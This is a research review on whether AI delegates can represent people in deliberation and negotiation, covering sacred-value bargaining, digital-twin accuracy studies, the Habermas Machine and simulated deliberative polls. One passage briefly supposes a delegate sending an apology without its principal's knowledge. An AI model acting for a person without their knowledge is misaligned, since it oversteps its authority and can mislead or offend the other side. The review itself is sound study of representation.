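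Added benefits such as money softened opposition among people who did not treat the issue as sacred, but made those who did angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Among people who treated it as sacred, a symbolic concession by the other side cut settlers' odds of strongly supporting a violent response by about three-quarters and roughly halved students' odds of intense anger and disgust.

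The settlers' original deal already ruled out taking in refugees, so the Palestinian concession added little practical value. Symbolic concessions also did not seem to make participants more confident that a deal would work. They appear to have cared about the concession itself, though a hypothetical question cannot show how they would react to a real treaty.

This is a problem for delegates that trade across issues, because a bargaining agent normally improves an offer when the other side refuses it. If some parents regard religious teaching in school as sacred, offering them a better timetable and then a new bus route could make them angrier each time. Their delegate could prevent this by saying that the subject is not negotiable. But parents who merely wanted a better deal would have a reason to say the same, since, as Schelling argued, binding oneself can strengthen one's bargaining position.

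The delegates could instead look for a concession on something the other parents also hold sacred, or for an acknowledgement that requires no one to give anything up. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, as saying in 2006 that talks about negotiating the right of return could follow an Israeli apology for 1948. An apology probably has to come from the people whose regret it expresses. If a delegate wrote and sent one without its principal's knowledge, it would be worth very little, and the recipient might take it as a further insult.

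### Ordinary conversations

Outside deliberative polls, people mostly discuss politics with those who already agree with them, and this can make their views more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarisation. Fishkin and colleagues, summarising it in their account of the Dallas weekend, give two causes. Suppose ten neighbours who all dislike the bar meet in somebody's kitchen. Each hears nine new complaints about the bar and almost nothing in its favour. Each also compares their view with the others' and feels some pressure to go along with them.

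The organisers in Dallas tried to prevent both effects. They randomly assigned people to groups, and trained moderators made sure each group considered arguments on both sides. Participants gave their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, so nobody had to vote in front of the group. More than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence them. An ordinary residents' meeting has few of these protections, so the Dallas results are a poor guide to what would happen there.

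Even a group with varied opinions may not listen to everyone equally. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, discuss the fear of domination, which is that a group's opinions will move towards those of its more advantaged members. Research reviewed by Minozzi and colleagues suggests that women's experience of a discussion depends on the mix of men and women in the group, and that belonging to the majority gives a person more influence. In their own online experiment, they found little evidence that women, non-white participants or people with less education benefited less from talking. But people can enjoy a discussion and learn from it without affecting the result.

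Participants in deliberative polls are also unusual in having agreed to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers. But in America in One Room, at least, they did not start out noticeably more open-minded than the control group. Before the event, the two groups gave almost identical answers when asked whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons.

A bigger difference from the dispute over the bar is that poll participants give individual opinions rather than make a joint decision, so a Republican who softened on refugees gave nothing up. A bar owner who agrees to turn off the music gives up $300 a night, and may find the neighbours' arguments less persuasive as a result.

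Talking in person also leaves out anyone who can't be in the room. A cleaner who works evenings can't attend a seven o'clock meeting where a barrister who lives above the bar can speak well. A delegate could at least put the cleaner's case, but the cleaner would still miss the discussion that might have changed their mind.

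## Whether AI stand-ins can deliberate for people

Suppose the cleaner who works evenings sends a delegate to the residents' meeting. The delegate argues for an 11 p.m. closing time for the bar, the meeting settles on midnight, and the cleaner finds out the next morning. The cleaner has less reason to feel bound by the result than a neighbour who attended and lost the argument, because the neighbour at least met the bar owner and heard the owner's reasons.

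The delegate might still be worth sending if it stated the cleaner's views accurately and changed its position when the cleaner would have. Researchers have studied the first condition much more than the second.

### How closely a model can match one person

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to imitate the person. Each person and their agent answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents chose the same answer as the person 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing.

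When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers. Park and colleagues divided the agents' 69% accuracy by this figure to get a "normalised" accuracy of 85%. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on this measure, or roughly 58% before the division. Using interviews therefore added about one correct answer for every nine questions. A 2026 revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* gives a slightly smaller advantage, with 83% for interviews and 74% for demographic facts.

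Normalised accuracy is a fair way to judge the method, but a delegate that casts one vote needs to match what the person would choose at that time, and the raw figure implies it would be wrong about three times in ten. A shorter interview may be nearly as good, since the agents still reached 79% after Park and colleagues removed four-fifths of each transcript. But in games where people divided real money, agents built from interviews did not clearly make fewer errors than agents built from demographic facts.

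A larger test was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied digital twins, models that each imitate a particular person. They built each twin from the person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave 1,784 people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by one-sixth of the scale and scored 0.83. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

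| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 points better than random answers, which score 63%. The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, although they improved the correlation. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues describe two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over events at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one, but the twins get the order right. The correct order helps a researcher find which people feel least in control, but it is less useful to a delegate, which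 has to identify which side its own principal is on.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on a well-known survey that shared some themes with the interviews, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions were new. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. No set-up raised the correlation above 0.23, though later models may do better.

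### Whose views the models get wrong

Peng and colleagues' twins tended to be less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. The correlation was also lower on political questions. Interviews may narrow some of these gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-represented ideological groups was 12 percentage points when the agents were given only demographic facts, and 8 points when they were given interviews. But the pattern is still a problem for public decisions. A cleaner has more to gain from a delegate than a barrister does, but would probably get a less accurate one.

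Many of the errors also went in the same direction. The twins' answers expressed more trust, more willingness to pay taxes for health care and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than those of the people they imitated. In a vote among 10,000 delegates, random mistakes would mostly cancel out, but mistakes in the same direction would add up and could change the result.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A model can achieve a low average error by guessing near the average, without knowing much about anyone, because most people are fairly close to it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing, and found that many models stayed close to what would be expected of people in general.

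*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins debates while the user is away. Each agent writes an opinion for its user and ranks proposed group statements, and an election rule picks the winner. When Low and colleagues analysed the site, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. Their average similarity scores were 0.75 and 0.65, where 1 means identical. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who took part in them may have had more distinctive views anyway. Still, the results suggest that a delegate should ask its user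 about a topic before speaking for them on it.

Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. It is at least as likely that most users never checked as that the agents were usually right. Correcting the notes also left the agent's earlier opinions in other debates unchanged, so users with the busiest agents would have the most to fix.

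### Replacing a member of the group

A delegate may not need to be an accurate copy of the person it represents. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) proposes that a stand-in represents someone well if the group's outcome is worth the same to its members as it would be if that person took part. By this standard, the stand-in can use different words than the person would.

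They tested this on a writing task that 2,290 people in Britain had already done in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. An AI mediator combined the opinions into a draft statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

Jarrett and colleagues trained two language models to predict these critiques from the question, the person's opinion and the draft. In groups the models had not seen, the researchers then replaced either one member's critique or everyone's with a model's prediction, and had the mediator revise the draft again. A separate model estimated how much each member whose critique had been replaced would agree with the new statement.

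Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when trained stand-ins replaced people, even when they replaced the whole group. Untrained models did significantly worse. In one example, a person supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model made the same point, while the smaller one wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances well.

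Replacing one person with a stand-in is an easier test than it seems. When another model compared the final statements, the choice of stand-in made little difference if only one critique changed, probably because the mediator tends to ignore critiques that differ from the rest. A stand-in can therefore pass without influencing the result, which wouldn't help someone with an unusual problem. Replacing everyone is a more revealing test, and the larger trained model did clearly better on it than the others.

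The stand-ins also had an advantage, because each person had already written an opinion on the exact question. No human judged the final statements. Jarrett and colleagues say that only people's own endorsement can settle whether a stand-in represents them. They also say they built theirs for simulations, not to replace people who are accountable for decisions.

### The Habermas Machine

The mediator in that task is the Habermas Machine, which keeps people in the process. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. One language model drafts many possible group statements from the members' written opinions. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses those predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. The members then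 rank those drafts themselves, criticise the winner and vote on revised versions.

The system thus contains a simple stand-in for each member. A wrong prediction by a stand-in only leads to a worse draft, which people can reject, whereas a delegate that makes the same mistake casts the wrong vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues asked one member of each of 75 groups to write the group statement, with a bonus if the others preferred it. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and the comparison covered only first drafts. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first draft about two-thirds of the time, so their criticism improved the result.

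Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. Since one person changing sides can add 40 points, this is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one in five discussions.

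People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. This shows that a good common statement helps people converge more than reading separate opinions does, but not that the machine works better than conversation, because these people could not reply to each other or ask questions. The groups also seem to have converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

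The mediator's texts gave minority opinions weight at least in proportion to their share, although seeking agreement could have led it to neglect them. In divided groups, 29% of opinions were minority ones, and they had a weight of 29% in the first drafts, judging by where the texts fell between the two sides. Their weight rose to 36% after the critiques. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

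Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population, who met online for three weekly sessions. Agreement within groups rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

Critics object to the goal more than to the results. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that choices such as what the system maximises and how it combines rankings assume a view of what deliberation is for. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one such choice. An earlier version of the system could favour either the statement with the highest average approval or the one that the most dissatisfied member disliked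 least. If nine neighbours want music and one can't sleep, those rules could produce opposite statements.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, raises a related objection, arguing that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The original experiments did little to strengthen these relationships, since members wrote in private and never spoke to each other. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may lose the chance to form relationships. Some people may not want an AI mediator at all, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that certain groups can be much less willing to accept one.

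Statements that everyone can accept may be too vague to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a group statement on their platform, using two language models to rate how well the statements represented the agents. The method that rated best scored only about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Asking one model to be specific raised that score to between 3 and 4, but the two judging models gave sharply different ratings of how well the result still represented the agents.

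### A guarantee for minorities

A group can publish several statements instead of forcing everyone into one. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method that took free-text opinions from 100 people and produced a list of five statements, with a mathematical guarantee about whom the list represents.

Suppose n people get a list of k statements, and the method assigns each person to one statement, with about n/k people per statement. The list has "balanced justified representation" if there is no group of at least n/k people who all rate their assigned statements below a threshold θ but would all rate the same statement missing from the list at least θ.

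With 100 parents and five statements, any 20 parents can make such an objection. If 20 parents would all rate "no limits on phones" at 6 out of 7, the list must give at least one of them a statement that they rate 6 or higher. This protects organised minorities fairly well but individuals less, since the other 19 could still get a statement they like less. The equal groups also keep the list in proportion. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), points out that without them, two opposite statements could take up equal space even if far more people held one view.

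According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), no other method of this kind then had a provable guarantee of representation. But the method uses a language model to predict how much each person would like a new statement and to write statements that a given group would like. If the model misjudges what the cleaner would like, the list may satisfy the guarantee for the predicted preferences without representing the cleaner's real ones. The 2025 version relaxes the guarantee by a fixed margin, so small shortfalls do not count.

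A fair list also doesn't settle the decision. A council could learn from it that 60 residents want the bar to close at eleven and 40 want midnight, but the council would still have to choose one closing time.

### Predicting a change of mind

The strongest claim for an AI delegate is that it could change its position after hearing the reasons, as the person it represents would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this, using a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors.

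Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of survey respondents, giving each agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a second condition, which the researchers call a sealed monologue, each agent saw only its own earlier statements. The table shows what share of those who took a side wanted to resume construction.

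| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | – |
| GPT-6-luna agents | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash agents | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% |
| Range across six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% | 28–49% |

The real panel favoured finishing the reactors throughout. With every model, the agents ended up opposing it, and their positions shifted about as much when they heard from nobody else. In another of the study's experiments, the debates seemed good, with respectful exchanges and reasons on both sides, but groups in which no agent changed its position scored about as well on most measures of quality.

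Jang and colleagues also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied its stated source. In all six models, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When it was presented as the agent's own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% changed sides. People in a discussion seem to respond to reasons and personal experiences instead. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reviews studies in which opinions moved more when speakers offered these.

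In the study's debates on other policies, about half of the agents changed sides when nothing reminded them of their starting position. Far fewer did when the prompt restated it in one line. A supplier could therefore make a delegate stubborn or persuadable by adding or removing a sentence, without learning how persuadable the person it represents is.

The test has limits. Five facts are much less than a two-hour interview, and the real session lasted three days and included experts and moderators. The organisers released individual answers only from the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could compare group totals but not individual changes. The real total also hardly moved, so delegates that started with the correct views and could not change them would have matched it almost perfectly. Those delegates would have done badly in Dallas, where many participants changed their minds.

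In a better test, researchers would interview each participant before a deliberative poll and build a delegate for that person. They would give the delegate the briefing papers and a transcript of the person's discussion, then compare its final answers with the person's. The questions would have to be new, because models may have learned the results of a past poll, as all six of Jang and colleagues' models had.

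Overall accuracy would not show whether delegates can predict who changes sides during deliberation. Suppose 30 of 100 participants do. Delegates that never change sides would be right about 70 people. Delegates that catch 15 of the 30 changes but wrongly change sides for 15 other people would also be right about 70. Only the second set gives any information about who would change, so researchers would have to score the changes separately. They would also need a control group that skips the deliberation, because participants in Park and colleagues' study changed 19% of their answers in two weeks without deliberating. Running the delegates again without the transcript would show whether the other participants' reasons affected the delegates' answers.

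Even accurate predictions would raise a problem. Suppose the delegate correctly predicts that the cleaner would have accepted midnight after hearing from the bar owner. The cleaner hasn't heard from the bar owner and still wants eleven, so they couldn't tell an accurate prediction from a betrayal. Researchers would therefore also have to ask people whether they accept decisions based on what they would have thought.

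A delegate could avoid the problem by passing on the bar owner's argument before the vote and letting the cleaner decide, as Pitkin's standard for representatives suggests. *Agora* (2026) uses AI similarly, letting people explore the reasoning in real interviews and see how changes to a policy would shift support for it. Jang and colleagues also think models may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting opinions, though they could not check whether real people would make those arguments.
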